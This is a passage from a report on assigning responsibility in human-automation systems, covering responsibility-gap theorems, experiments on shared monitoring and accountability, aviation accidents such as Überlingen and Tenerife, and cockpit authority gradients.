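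Like the simple volunteer's dilemma, the theorem relies on conditions that real teams cannot meet. It covers only decisions with two possible outcomes. With three, one person may be able to block any particular outcome without being able to guarantee any of them, which is enough to avoid gaps. The theorem also assumes that people know everything that has happened so far. Naumov and Tao give the example of drawing straws. If Alice holds a long and a short straw and Bob picks one, Bob always has a winning move but does not know which it is, so it would be unfair to blame him for choosing wrongly. A captain who has misheard the clearance is in the same position, able to set the right altitude but unaware of which one it is. When information is incomplete, Naumov and Tao therefore require that the person also knew how to prevent the outcome. Under this requirement, the gap-free mechanisms fall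 strictly between a narrower and a wider version of elected dictatorship. In the narrower version, the dictator knows how to bring about both outcomes. In the wider one, the dictator knows how to bring about one of them and has a strategy for the other, perhaps without knowing it.

The companion paper, *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making* (Naumov and Tao, 2025), deals with the opposite problem, in which two or more people are responsible for the same outcome. Naumov and Tao call this diffusion of responsibility, but "overlap" is clearer here because the term describes who could have prevented the outcome, whether or not anyone feels less duty as a result. They prove that when people act one after another and know what came before, any mechanism without overlap is an elected dictatorship. With only two people, avoiding overlap requires one of them to be a dictator from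 the start.

Having a final authority does not by itself prevent overlapping responsibility, as Naumov and Tao show with American lawmaking. Congress, treated as a single agent, can kill a bill or pass it over the president's veto, so it is a dictator from the start. Yet if the president vetoes a bill and Congress lets it die, both are responsible, because either could have made it law.

It isn't clear that a safety engineer should want to prevent overlapping responsibility, though Naumov and Tao worry that it leads to mutual blame and to bystanders who do nothing. Airlines put two pilots in a cockpit so that either can prevent an accident, and without overlap only one of them could.

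Their definition also leads to an odd result for the altitude error. If the captain has the last chance to touch the dial, the first officer who set 6,000 feet is not responsible at all, because setting 7,000 would not have guaranteed the right altitude. The captain could still have changed it. Only the captain is responsible under this definition, which matches the law about who answers for the flight, even though the first officer made the mistake. This is a good reason to treat the definition as one test of responsibility among several.

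A third paper, *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025), considers whether making people act in a fixed order helps. In its example, a dance team has to present a man and a woman in the same colour. Ann, Bob and Charles each own a red, a white and a blue costume. If they choose without consulting each other and no pair matches, nobody is responsible, because nobody could have guaranteed a match. If Ann picks first, this responsibility gap disappears, but both men are responsible for a mismatch, because either could have matched her. If the men pick first, Ann alone is responsible, because she can always match one of them.

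Having people decide in sequence does not always make one of them answerable for the outcome. In many US states, a prisoner on death row gets clemency only if the clemency board and the governor both support it, so neither can guarantee that the prisoner lives, whichever decides first. To fix this, the state would have to let one of them grant clemency alone.

Jiang and Naumov look only at responsibility for bad outcomes, which matters in practice. Suppose fish in a river die only if two factories both pollute it. If the fish die, there is no responsibility gap, because either factory could have saved them. Yet neither factory is a dictator, since neither can kill the fish by itself. If an organisation cares only that somebody is responsible for every disaster, it may be enough for one person to have the power to stop an action, without the power to order it.

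In a large system it is hard to tell whether an arrangement has gaps or overlap. Jiang and Naumov prove that when the rules are written as a logical formula, checking for overlap is Π₂-complete and checking for gaps is Π₃-complete. No method can always solve such problems quickly unless P = NP, which is an open question. For a crew of two or three, a person can write out the cases by hand.

### Two people watching one machine

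The theorems identify who could have acted, but they do not predict whether anyone will. The best evidence on that comes from a series of experiments in Berlin in which people monitored a simulated chemical plant, either alone or at the same time as a partner. In the first, which Domeinski and colleagues published in 2007, people who believed that a crewmate was watching the same automated process checked it less often than people who believed they were alone, and were at greater risk of missing its failures. However, the lone operators did so well that a pair could hardly have done better, so the experiment could not show whether a second person was still worth having.

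In *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation* (2016), Cymek, Jahn and Manzey studied this question with 36 people, nearly all of them students. Each participant did mental arithmetic to order chemicals, opened and closed valves to change coolant, and supervised an automated system that diagnosed the state of one reaction chamber after another. To check a diagnosis fully, the participant had to click on two readings, starting within five seconds. Half of the instructions described the supervision as one person's job, while the other half described it as shared with a crewmate behind a partition at the next workstation and stated that only the team's performance counted. A check by either partner counted for both.

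Over 48 minutes, people working alone fully checked an average of 112 of the 144 diagnoses, while people with a partner fully checked 85, a quarter fewer. The lone operators checked slightly more as time went on and the others slightly less. In questionnaires, people with partners confirmed that they knew they were not solely responsible for the monitoring. But they reported feeling just as liable for it and just as motivated as the lone operators did, so asking them how seriously they took the job would not have revealed that they checked less.

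Cymek and colleagues then counted the diagnoses that at least one member of a pair had checked. The average was 125, not significantly more than the 112 for one person. They concluded that loafing can cancel the benefit of a second person, but the figures are also compatible with a smaller loss. Two people who each checked as often as a lone operator, independently of each other, would have covered about 137 diagnoses. The pairs achieved roughly half of that improvement, and with so few people the true figure could be well above or below half. The automation never failed during the session, so the experiment measured how much people checked but not how many errors they would have caught.

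Cymek and colleagues report that the political scientist Scott Sagan calculated what would happen if loafing cut individual reliability by about 15% with each person added. Crews of two or three would still be more reliable than one person, but as crews grew larger, they would eventually become less reliable than someone working alone.

Later experiments in the series tested a remedy. Manzey, Boehme and Schoebel (2013), in *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring*, divided 46 people into three groups. One group worked alone, one worked with a partner, and the third worked with a partner but expected the researchers to track each person's monitoring and report it back afterwards. Expecting feedback reduced the loafing. People in the ordinary pairs checked significantly less than those in either other group and were more likely to miss a surprise failure.

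The two experiments in *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) produced a clearer result. People who shared the monitoring and expected only a team evaluation found 25% fewer automation failures than people working alone, and a pair's combined performance was no better than one person's. People who shared the monitoring but expected individual feedback checked about as much and found about as many failures as people working alone, so their pairs did better than one person.

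The volunteer's dilemma predicts roughly this result once each player has a small personal stake. The feedback seems to have been enough without a fine or a bonus, although some participants may have cared mainly about looking competent to the researchers. In a master's thesis, *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, Wilkins (2019) points out that most experiments on accountability are short and that nobody knows how long its effects last. A pilot who has received the same satisfactory feedback every month for ten years may pay it little attention.

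None of these experiments put one partner in charge as the designated monitor, with the other there to help. In the pairs that did well, the partners were equals and each expected to be evaluated individually, so the results support measuring each person's work but don't show whether naming a leader helps. According to the model, the helper would relax. If so, a hospital or airline that named one responsible person and evaluated only that person could bring back the problem that the Berlin researchers had removed.

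### Being told and being evaluated

In the Berlin experiments, individual feedback changed the behaviour of people who could otherwise avoid responsibility because they had a partner. Other researchers have tried to make people accountable when they share the work only with a machine, with less consistent results.

In 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published an experiment on accountability. People whom the experimenters made responsible beforehand for their overall performance or the quality of their decisions verified more of the system's recommendations and made better decisions, according to *Check the box!*, a study of AI in hiring by Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023). Wilkins reports that accountability reduced both missed events and commission errors. The wording of the duty probably matters a good deal, because answering for the whole job gives a person a reason to check, while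 answering only for speed gives them a reason not to.

Shah and Bliss (2017), in *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, found something similar in a simulated combat task. Fifty-two students identified targets with an automated aid that was right 80% of the time for some students and 60% for others. Those with the less reliable aid made more identification errors, but the difference disappeared among students whom the researchers had made accountable. Perhaps these students relied less on the aid when it was poor, as a supervisor of an unreliable machine should.

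The same approach failed with professional pilots. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots from modern "glass" cockpits fly simulated flights on which the automation gave them opportunities to err. Making the pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance. But pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance and for how they worked with the automation were more likely to check it against other instruments, and made fewer errors.

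One explanation is that pilots are already accountable when they come to the simulator, because their licences and careers depend on their conduct, so an experimenter's instructions may add very little. The students had no such background, so the same instructions could make more difference to them. Another possibility is that careful pilots both check more and feel more accountable, in which case the feeling does not cause the checking. Mosier and colleagues found the link between feeling accountable and checking only when they went back over the data, and it rests on the pilots' own reports. The same pilots also tended to "remember" seeing instrument readings that had not been there, so their recollections are not a precise guide to their state of mind during the flight.

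*The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (Burdick, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) had already reported that people who saw themselves as accountable showed less automation bias. It adds little independent support, because the same four researchers wrote both papers and may have used some of the same data.

Kupfer and colleagues tested the simplest intervention, telling people that they are responsible. In their experiment, 93 people, mostly psychology students, acted as recruiters. For each of two jobs, they chose five of ten applicants using a dashboard that rated each applicant's suitability. The researchers had planted three errors in each set of ratings. Two applicants had high ratings although they lacked an essential qualification, and one had a low rating because the system had not recognised an Austrian academic title. Participants could see the errors only if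 they clicked through to the applicants' details.

All participants received basic instructions. One group also read that similar systems make errors and that checking was essential. Another read that European data protection law required them to verify the ratings, that they were responsible for the decision, and that they would have to answer questions about their reasoning afterwards. This last group agreed more strongly that they had checked the ratings because they felt responsible, scoring 3.5 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.6 for people who received only the basic instructions.

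The computer logs did not support this. On the first job, people with the basic instructions opened 8.3 pages of detailed information on average, those who had read about their responsibility opened 10.5, and those who had read about errors opened 15.2. Only the group that had read about errors differed significantly from the basic group. People who checked more tended to choose better applicants, so more checking would have been useful.

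These results don't rule out an effect of telling people they are responsible. With about 30 people per group, the data are compatible with anything from four fewer pages to eight more. The choices are even less informative, because every group picked more than four of the five right applicants on average and had almost no room to improve. The question about felt responsibility was whether people had checked because of their responsibility under data protection law. This is also a poor measure, because only one group had just read about that law.

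Still, the warning about errors had more effect than the reminder of responsibility, plausibly because people who learn that the ratings could be wrong have a reason to check them. Being reminded that they would be at fault matters less to people who trust the dashboard, since they don't expect any errors. Kupfer and colleagues suggest that organisations go further and plant errors in such systems, then point them out to people who miss them. This would also make it possible to evaluate individuals. In ordinary work, errors are rare and often come to light much later, if at all, so nobody can tell whether a person checked carefully or was just lucky.

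Kupfer and colleagues also suggest that their participants did not check more because accountability helps when people must answer for how they decide rather than for the result. Earlier research supports this distinction, but it does not fit their own experiment very well, since the instructions told people to expect questions about their reasoning. A better explanation, which they also raise, may be that all participants in experiments expect somebody to evaluate them. If so, the experiment compared people who felt somewhat accountable with people who felt slightly more so.

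Wilkins had forty people play a resource-management game with an automated partner. Half expected an interview afterwards, and the other half believed no one was collecting any data. Unlike in earlier experiments, no researcher was in the room to act as an authority figure. People who expected an interview shared more resources with their partner, and *Accountability Increases Resource Sharing*, which appears to report the same experiment, adds that they took more time.

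Accountability changed how people behaved in this game, but not the joint score or how ready they said they were to justify their decisions. In the hiring experiment, telling people they were responsible changed what they said and had no detectable effect on their behaviour. Both experiments are small, and Wilkins compared eleven measures, which makes a chance result more likely. Still, together with the Berlin questionnaires, they give a reason not to judge any scheme of accountability by asking people whether they feel accountable.

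### When having to explain oneself helps

The psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed the evidence in 1999 and found that accountability makes people think harder only in some circumstances. According to Wilkins's summary of the review, the benefits were usually greatest when people learned before deciding that they would have to account for their decision, and when the audience was unknown to them.

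Timing matters because a pilot who expects to explain a descent can still check the display again. A pilot who learns of the inquiry after landing can only explain what has already happened, and has every reason to present it in the best light. Psychologists call this self-justification defensive bolstering. It can also affect later decisions, because people find it harder to reverse a choice they have publicly defended.

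The audience matters because people can prepare for questions by examining the evidence and thinking of objections or, with much less effort, by working out what the questioner wants to hear. In a 1983 experiment by Tetlock, people who expected to justify their views to somebody who held a different position either thought about the issue in a more complex way or shifted their views. In other experiments by Tetlock, people who expected to justify their judgments reasoned better. They gave less weight to whatever they had heard first, and they were less quick to attribute other people's behaviour to character while ignoring their situation. Giving less weight to the first thing heard could be valuable when an automated system gives its answer before anyone has looked at the evidence.

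In a hierarchy, it is difficult to make people answer to an unknown audience. Wilkins observes that in real life people usually know to whom they answer, such as a manager. Subordinates tend to know their manager's opinions, and may find it easier to agree with those opinions than to check them. Making one person answerable to a superior could therefore lead that person to think carefully about the superior's preferences and much less about the aircraft, patient or spreadsheet they are responsible for.

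Some existing rules avoid this problem better than others. American pilots know before they take off that the regulator may ask for a written report if they break a flight rule in an emergency, but in the middle of an engine failure they have little chance of guessing what a particular official would like to read. A captain who must explain every late arrival to a manager known to hate delays also knows of the duty in advance, but can tell which answer will please the manager.

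## Giving the responsible person the power to act

Evaluating people individually gives them a reason to check, but checking helps only if they can act on what they find. A captain may watch a descent closely, expect to be held responsible for it, and still crash because a warning came too late or the controls did not respond.

### The extra job of watching

Ijtsma, Pritchett and Bhattacharyya argue in *Computational Simulation of Authority-Responsibility Mismatches in Air-Ground Function Allocation* (2015) that every mismatch between authority and responsibility, such as when a captain is responsible for what the autopilot does, creates extra monitoring work for whoever is responsible. They credit the idea of a mismatch to Woods (1985). They use "authority" more narrowly than this report does, to mean only the job of carrying out a task and not the power to stop or change it.

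A captain who sets the altitude ordinarily knows what the setting is. If the first officer sets it instead, the captain has to check the display against the clearance and be ready to step in, so handing over one task creates another. Airlines make this second task explicit by naming a pilot monitoring, but newer kinds of operation may not assign it to anyone. A designer who then looks only at who carries out each task, without counting the monitoring, will overestimate how much work the handover saves.

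Ijtsma and colleagues estimated this hidden work by simulating three airliners approaching Amsterdam's Schiphol airport under one air traffic controller. They sorted the work into eight types, such as controlling speed, planning the descent and handling unusual situations, and assigned each type to either the crews or the controller. Combining five ways of dividing the tasks with five ways of dividing the responsibility gave 25 arrangements, only five of which had no mismatch between the two. At one extreme, the crews did everything and the controller was responsible for all of it.

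Giving the crews more tasks raised their workload and lowered the controller's. But when the simulation also counted monitoring, an agent's total workload depended more on what it was responsible for than on the tasks it performed. The monitoring also came in bursts. In one arrangement, the controller had three periods of heavy monitoring, and the last began just as a two-minute peak in other work was ending. Sharing the tasks evenly had another drawback, because the crews and the controller then needed more information from one another.

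These results describe the arrangements, not human behaviour. The simulated pilots and controllers never made mistakes or ran late, and the program added a monitoring action wherever it found a mismatch, so the simulation could not have shown that mismatches are harmless. It is more useful for planning, to find out whether a system would overload someone before anyone builds it. Workload is not the only thing to check, and *Measuring human-automation function allocation*, a paper on how to evaluate such divisions of work, covers eight issues, including how stable the work environment is.

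A later simulation by Pritchett's group at Penn State examined how well the monitoring would work. *Enabling Novel Collaborative Control Paradigms between Humans and Machines*, a 2025 NASA paper by Neogi, Graydon and colleagues, describes how the group modelled a day of cookie deliveries by drone, with five electric vehicles making 60 flights. One vehicle's battery was deteriorating, and unless somebody noticed, the vehicle would eventually take off without enough energy to finish its flight. The researchers tried several types of monitoring, and none was perfect. Accuracy varied a good deal with who had which information and when they checked. Busy agents put off monitoring until it was too late to help.

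The NASA paper is mainly about electric aircraft that take off and land vertically, which may carry one pilot and a lot of automation. Earlier studies found such aircraft hard to control as they slow down and their rotors take over from their wings, so designers have proposed an automatic hover mode. It might switch itself on below a certain speed, or bring the aircraft to a stop at a chosen point. Neogi and colleagues warn that some versions would make it harder for pilots to keep track of what the aircraft is doing and require them to check the displays frequently. These versions could therefore add to the pilot's work during a delicate part of the flight that the mode was meant to make easier.

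In some failures the pilot may have no power to act. Neogi and colleagues write that if the system controlling the rotors of an eight-rotor aircraft suffered a catastrophic fault, it is unclear what a pilot could do, if anything. If a safety analysis lists "pilot takes over" as the safeguard against such a fault, the aircraft may in fact have none. Neogi and colleagues want designers to ask whether the pilot would understand the situation, have time to respond, and still have the necessary skill after long periods of letting the automation fly.

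Pritchett made a similar complaint in a talk reported by Aerospace America (2026). Under US rules, a pilot can delegate authority to an automated system and take it back, but cannot delegate responsibility for a safe outcome. Yet most such systems cannot recognise when they are reaching their limits and ask for help, so the pilot has to wait for something to go wrong. Pritchett cited a 1951 National Research Council report as evidence that people are poor monitors. Neogi and colleagues take the same report to show only that people are poor *passive* monitors, and argue that badly designed tools and tasks may account for some of the failures. The Berlin experiments support this narrower reading, since participants monitored more when they expected individual feedback.

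Removing the person would remove the mismatch, but it would also remove someone who can handle malfunctions. According to Pritchett, technical malfunctions occur on roughly 20% of normal commercial flights, and pilots usually deal with them without difficulty. Neogi and colleagues cite a review of major incidents in which pilots prevented a possible catastrophe. Equipment had malfunctioned in 55% of these incidents, and in over 45% of those cases there was no checklist or set procedure for the malfunction. Accident statistics leave out most of these successes.

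### Keeping responsibility within a person's ability

Researchers working on highly automated cars have put the underlying principle into a design rule. Nobody should have more responsibility than authority, or more authority than ability:

responsibility ≤ authority ≤ ability.

"Ability" includes time, information and equipment as well as skill. The first inequality is about fairness, because people should not have to answer for things they have no right to change. The second is about safety, because it is dangerous to give someone the right to control something they can't control. Responsibility, authority and ability have no common unit, so people can use the rule as a reminder to compare them for each task.

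The rule also covers control, meaning who is directing events at a given moment. Control should lie with whoever has the ability and authority for it, and more control should bring more responsibility. The worst violation would be a machine having all the control while a person keeps all the responsibility. A captain using autopilot comes close to this, which is defensible only because the captain can take over.

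A driver's or a car's ability to drive can change within seconds, as when the driver nods off or fog blocks the car's sensors. If the car then hands back control, it may leave nobody driving. In a European project on automated driving, the car therefore kept control until the driver showed signs of having taken over, for example by turning the wheel or pressing a pedal. If the driver did not respond, the car brought itself to a safe stop.

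The same project knowingly broke the rule in emergencies. When a crash was too close for a human to react, the car could take control and brake, but the driver could still override it. This left the driver with authority over a situation the designers thought no driver could handle. They accepted this because the law required that drivers always be able to override the car.

The rule shows that an assignment is out of balance, but not how to fix it. If a pilot cannot recover from a rotor fault, the manufacturer could install a backup that the pilot can use, or the law could make the manufacturer responsible instead. Either change satisfies the rule. The backup directly makes the aircraft safer, whereas moving the responsibility makes the blame fairer but improves safety only if it leads the manufacturer to improve the design.

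### Measuring what a person contributes

Whether a person has any real influence is partly a question of fact, and Douer and Meyer (2018) proposed a way to measure that influence in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*. They measure causal responsibility, the share of an outcome that comes from the person rather than the machine. Their measure uses entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty in information theory. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and an event that is certain to happen has an entropy of 0.

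Let Y be everything the machine has worked out, including its recommendation, and Z the action finally taken. H(Z) is the uncertainty about the action before anyone knows Y, and H(Z|Y) is the uncertainty that remains once they do. Douer and Meyer define the person's share as

Resp(Z) = H(Z|Y) / H(Z).

It is 0 if the machine's output completely determines what happens, and 1 if knowing that output is no help in predicting what happens. With an alarm or a recommendation, the person makes the final choice, X, so Z depends only on X and the formula becomes

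Resp(Z) = H(X|Y) / H(X) = [H(X,Y) − H(Y)] / H(X),

where H(X,Y) is the uncertainty about the choice and the recommendation taken together.

Suppose an inspector has an accurate aid that shows a red light for 500 of 1,000 parts and a green light for the other 500. The inspector follows its advice for 95% of the red lights and 95% of the green lights.

| | Inspector rejects | Inspector accepts |
|---|---|---|
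| Aid shows red | 475 | 25 |
| Aid shows green | 25 | 475 |

The aid's lights split evenly, and so do the inspector's decisions, so H(Y) and H(X) are both 1 bit. For the joint entropy, take each cell's probability p and add up −p log₂ p over the four cells:

H(X,Y) = −2 × 0.475 × log₂ 0.475 − 2 × 0.025 × log₂ 0.025 ≈ 1.29 bits.

The inspector's share is therefore (1.29 − 1) / 1, or about 29%. This is much more than the 5% of decisions on which the inspector and the aid disagreed, because not knowing when the inspector will disagree makes every decision a little harder to predict. If the inspector followed the aid 99% of the time, the share would be about 8%, and at 99.9%, about 1%.

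The calculation doesn't use information about which parts were faulty. An inspector who ignored the aid and tossed a coin would score 100%. One who always did the opposite of its advice would score 0, as would an excellent inspector who examined every part independently and always agreed with a perfect aid. The measure is an average over many decisions, so it gives no special weight to a single override that prevents a disaster. A low score is a good reason to ask what the person is there for, but it doesn't prove that the person is useless.

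Douer and Meyer then calculated the measure for a perfectly rational person who knows how good the aid is. They rate the person and the aid by d′, which measures how well each can tell the two kinds of case apart. When the aid's d′ is more than double the person's, the person's share falls below 20%. When it is more than triple, the share is close to zero. These figures assume that the person and the aid's designers agree on how bad each kind of mistake is. If they disagree sharply, a rational person relies less on the aid even when it is much more accurate.

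The main example is an automatic weapon. In one version it fires only if an operator approves, and in another it fires unless the operator vetoes. In the model, the operator's share of control is the same in both versions, because the operator has the same information and the final say. Policy debates, by contrast, treat them as very different degrees of human control. However, the model leaves out time. If the operator is slow to decide, the first weapon doesn't fire but the second does, so the difference could matter a great deal in practice.

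### What people did with a better machine

Real people insisted on a bigger role than a rational person would. Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, had 60 students act as quality inspectors. The students saw rectangles of varying height and decided whether each was a good part or a defective one. Defective parts were taller on average, but their heights overlapped with those of good parts, and the researchers changed the overlap to make the task harder or easier. Every student worked with two aids, one that was right 69% of the time and another that was right 87% of the time. Afterwards, the students answered questions about how much they had contributed.

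| Student's ability | Aid's accuracy | Predicted share | Measured share | Contribution students felt they made (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 69% | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| Low | 87% | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| High | 69% | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| High | 87% | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |

The prediction failed badly in one case. Students with low ability and the accurate aid should have followed it nearly all the time, but their measured share was almost four times the predicted one. As a result, they told good parts from bad less well than the aid did alone (a d′ of 2.0 against 2.3), so they would have done better to obey it without looking at the rectangles. Giving a person the power to override a machine is useful only if the person has information the machine lacks, or can at least tell when it is likely to be wrong.

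The students had a fairly good sense of their own contribution, which rose and fell with the measured share across the four conditions. But the analysis suggests that they based this sense mostly on how good the aid seemed, and less on how much they had actually influenced the decisions. A person working with an impressive but faulty machine might therefore feel less responsible than they should.

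A second experiment, with 30 students of low ability, tested the prediction about disagreement over mistakes. One of its two accurate aids almost never missed a defect, but about half of its red lights were false alarms. With this aid, the students' measured share was 85%, compared with the model's prediction of 73%. With the other aid, which weighed mistakes as the students did, their measured share was 43%, again far above the predicted 12%.

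People watching an operator are less sensitive than the operator to how much the machine contributes. In *Judging One's Own or Another Person's Responsibility in Interactions With Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2022), 30 students did the same kind of task while 30 others sat behind them and watched. Those doing the task rated their own contribution at 4.5 out of 7 with the poor aid and 2.5 with the accurate one. The observers' ratings fell only from 4.2 to 3.1. They noticed that one aid was better, but gave it less credit for the decisions than its users did. Douer and Meyer also mention an earlier study of a factory control room in which managers held operators more responsible for bad outcomes than was justified. An inquiry that makes the same mistake may blame an operator who was right to trust the system.

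*Don't blame me* (2026), a study of people overseeing an automated system, reports that participants who had no meaningful choice felt they knew less, and saw a weaker link between themselves and a drone crash, than participants who had one. This seems a reasonable reaction. It also suggests that organisations may struggle to create a sense of responsibility by naming someone as responsible for a process that the person cannot change.

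### Whose instruction wins

The low-ability students in Douer and Meyer's study had time to weigh the aid's advice against their own judgement and still did worse than the aid alone. Pilots about to collide have much less time, and regulators have decided in advance which instruction they should follow. Regulators did this only after an accident in which two crews followed different instructions.

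On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev Tu-154 carrying 69 people, many of them schoolchildren, and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft with two pilots were on converging paths at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. The controller responsible for them, in Zurich, noticed the conflict late and told the Tupolev to descend. Seven seconds later, the collision-avoidance systems on the two aircraft, which exchange signals to coordinate their instructions, instructed the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend.

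One of the men in the Tupolev's cockpit pointed out that the system was telling them to climb. The commander replied that the controller was guiding them down. The controller, who could not see the systems' instructions, then repeated the instruction to descend. The Boeing's crew followed their system's instruction and descended too. The aircraft collided 36 seconds after the systems' first instructions, killing all 71 people aboard.

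Either source of instructions could have kept the aircraft apart. If both crews had followed their systems, one would have climbed while the other descended. If both had followed the controller, the Tupolev would have descended while the Boeing stayed level. Both rules were sensible, but the aircraft collided because one crew followed its system and the other followed the controller. The crews needed to follow the same rule, much as the residents in the volunteer's dilemma needed to know who would phone.

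Under the international rules of the time, the commander was responsible for taking whatever action would best avoid a collision, and pilots were to use their best judgement when the collision avoidance system gave an instruction. The rules did not clearly cover instructions that contradicted the controller's. The Tupolev's operating manual described air traffic control as the most important means of avoiding collisions and the system as an additional aid, so the crew had some basis for obeying the controller. The German investigators concluded in 2004 that the regulations and manuals were incomplete and partly contradictory. There had been a warning seventeen months before the collision, when two Japan Airlines jets narrowly missed each other after one crew followed a controller and the other followed its system.

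In November 2003, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for aviation, gave the system's instruction priority. Pilots must follow it immediately, even if a controller has told them otherwise, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. They must never manoeuvre in the opposite direction. This is sensible because the system measures the other aircraft's position directly and coordinates the two manoeuvres, while a controller has to speak to one crew at a time.

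ICAO's procedures also tell controllers not to interfere once a pilot reports such an instruction. The controller stops being responsible for keeping that aircraft clear of others affected by the manoeuvre until the conflict is over and normal control resumes. The controller therefore gives up authority and responsibility at the same time, as the design rule recommends. The pilot in command remains responsible for the flight, but no longer has to decide, with half a minute left, which of two instructions to follow.

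Pilots did not always follow the written rule. In 2007, James Kuchar and Ann Drumm of MIT Lincoln Laboratory reported on radar recordings of how pilots responded when the system told them to climb. Only 13% responded as its designers had assumed, starting within five seconds and reaching a climb of 1,500 feet per minute. Another 63% moved in the right direction but more slowly or gently, and 24% moved in the opposite direction.

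Kuchar and Drumm thought that some of the pilots who moved the wrong way had seen the other aircraft and decided that they didn't need to follow the instruction, so these figures don't mean that a quarter of pilots were heading for a collision. But a pilot can be looking at the wrong aircraft, and if the other crew follows its own system's instruction, moving the wrong way recreates the situation at Überlingen.

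To avoid slow or mistaken responses, some Airbus aircraft now let the autopilot carry out the avoidance manoeuvre while the pilots watch and can take over. In *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, Inagaki and Sheridan (2012) used probability theory to make a more general case for letting machines take over authority without a human command. Automating the manoeuvre brings back the monitoring problem, but only for a few seconds and when the crew already knows that something is wrong, which is easier than watching a reliable autopilot for hours.

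### Real and nominal responsibility

An assignment of responsibility is only nominal if the named person can be blamed for the outcome but could not change it in the situations that matter. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists several conditions that human oversight needs beyond the formal power to override a system. Overseers have to know that they may override the system, and their training should include cases in which it is known to be wrong. They need to see how confident the system is, and what its output is based on, when they decide. Overriding it must also not hurt their careers, as it might if their employer judges them by how many cases they get through.

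That last condition is easy to break unintentionally. Suppose an overseer has to approve 240 automated decisions in an eight-hour shift, which leaves two minutes for each. If a proper check takes ten minutes, the overseer can check at most 48 and has to approve the other 192 without a proper check, despite having the same formal authority over all 240.

The number of overrides is a poor test of whether an assignment of responsibility is real. An overseer who never overrides the system may be rubber-stamping its decisions, or the system may simply have made no mistakes. Frequent overrides aren't good evidence either, since Douer and Meyer's low-ability students often departed from the accurate aid and made the results worse. A better test would be to plant errors, as Kupfer and colleagues proposed for evaluating individuals. If about as many errors get through with the person there as without,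 the assignment is nominal, even if the person is conscientious. Outsiders may well blame the person anyway, as *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* found when drivers could not reasonably have avoided a crash.

The Zurich controller would probably have failed such a test that night. The controller had the authority to direct both aircraft, but was covering two workstations while a colleague rested. Maintenance work had disabled the main telephone lines and the radar screen's visual warning of conflicts. Controllers in Karlsruhe, Germany, saw the danger but had no authority to direct the aircraft. Their repeated calls to Zurich did not get through, so the controller who had that authority lacked the information. A second controller at the desk or a working telephone might have changed that, but a clearer statement of who was responsible would not have.

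## How rank affects whether warnings are given and heeded

The warnings from Karlsruhe never reached the controller in Zurich, but warnings also fail to get through in a cockpit, where the first officer sits within arm's reach of the captain.

### From noticing to acting

In the altitude error on the return leg, the captain is flying and dials in 6,000 feet instead of 7,000. The first officer can help correct the error only by noticing the wrong figure, deciding to mention it and putting it in words that the captain will recognise as a warning. The captain must then respond.

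A steep authority gradient can interfere with every step of giving and heeding a warning. A first officer who thinks highly of the captain may see 6,000 on the display and conclude that they misheard the clearance. A first officer who is sure of the error may still keep quiet, because the captain could take offence and may have some influence over the first officer's career. One who does speak may ask, "Did they say seven?", which the captain can mistake for idle curiosity. The captain may also dismiss a correct warning because it came from someone of lower rank.

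A very shallow authority gradient makes it easier to speak up but can make it harder to settle a disagreement. Suppose two captains of equal seniority fly together, and one hears a clearance to descend to 7,000 feet while the other hears 6,000. Both say so freely, but the pilot in command is reluctant to overrule an equal, and the aircraft keeps descending while they discuss it. *Finding your voice*, advice from MDDUS, a British organisation that defends doctors in legal disputes, gives delay over critical decisions in a crisis as the drawback of a shallow gradient. There is less evidence for this than for the effects of steep gradients, and it consists mostly of examples.

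### Tenerife

On 27 March 1977, a KLM Boeing 747 and a Pan Am Boeing 747 collided in fog on the runway at Los Rodeos airport in Tenerife, killing 583 people. The KLM captain had started to take off without permission while the Pan Am aircraft was still on the runway.

This captain was one of KLM's most senior training pilots and had examined the first officer for a 747 qualification about two months earlier, so the authority gradient was steep. Even so, he heeded the first warning. When he began to open the throttles, the first officer pointed out that they did not have air traffic control clearance, and the captain stopped and told him to ask for it.

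The controller then gave them a route to fly after take-off, which is not permission to take off. The captain started the take-off while the first officer was still reading the route back, and this time the first officer did not object. The controller told them to stand by, but a radio call from the Pan Am crew at the same moment drowned out most of the message. The flight engineer, who had heard that the Pan Am crew would report when they had left the runway, asked whether they were not clear of it yet. The captain answered emphatically that they were clear. The aircraft collided about fifteen seconds later.

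The engineer at Tenerife did voice a warning, though people often cite the accident as a case of juniors too frightened to speak. He phrased it as a question, and the captain answered it as one. The Spanish investigators thought the captain's prestige might explain why neither junior objected further, since they would have found it hard to imagine such an expert making so basic a mistake. If so, they trusted the captain too much, and encouraging them to be brave would not have changed that.

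### The words juniors choose

Linguists use the term "mitigation" for softening a remark to avoid giving offence. Goguen, Linde and Murphy (1986), in *Crew Communications as a Factor in Aviation Accidents*, measured it in the transcripts of eight airline accidents. They divided the talk into 1,725 units, such as requests and reports, and rated each as aggravated, direct, slightly softened or highly softened. Six airline professionals who rated a sample of 31 units agreed with the researchers about 80% of the time.

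Crew members softened their requests to superiors more than their requests to subordinates (p = .022). Captains were less likely to approve an action proposed in softened language (p = .008), though this result rests on only 62 proposals. When someone raised a new subject in softened language, the others were also more likely to let it drop.

Goguen and colleagues suggested training juniors to be more direct. But people also hedge when they are unsure, and a captain may be right to reject a suggestion that the speaker doubts. Researchers cannot tell from accident transcripts whether a hedged warning was sound but badly phrased or whether the speaker had good reason to be unsure.

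Goguen and colleagues found that crews spoke more directly in emergencies, but they counted a situation as an emergency only once the whole crew, including the captain, was attending to it. Their result therefore shows that people speak more directly once the captain already knows about the danger. It does not cover a first officer who alone has noticed the wrong altitude.

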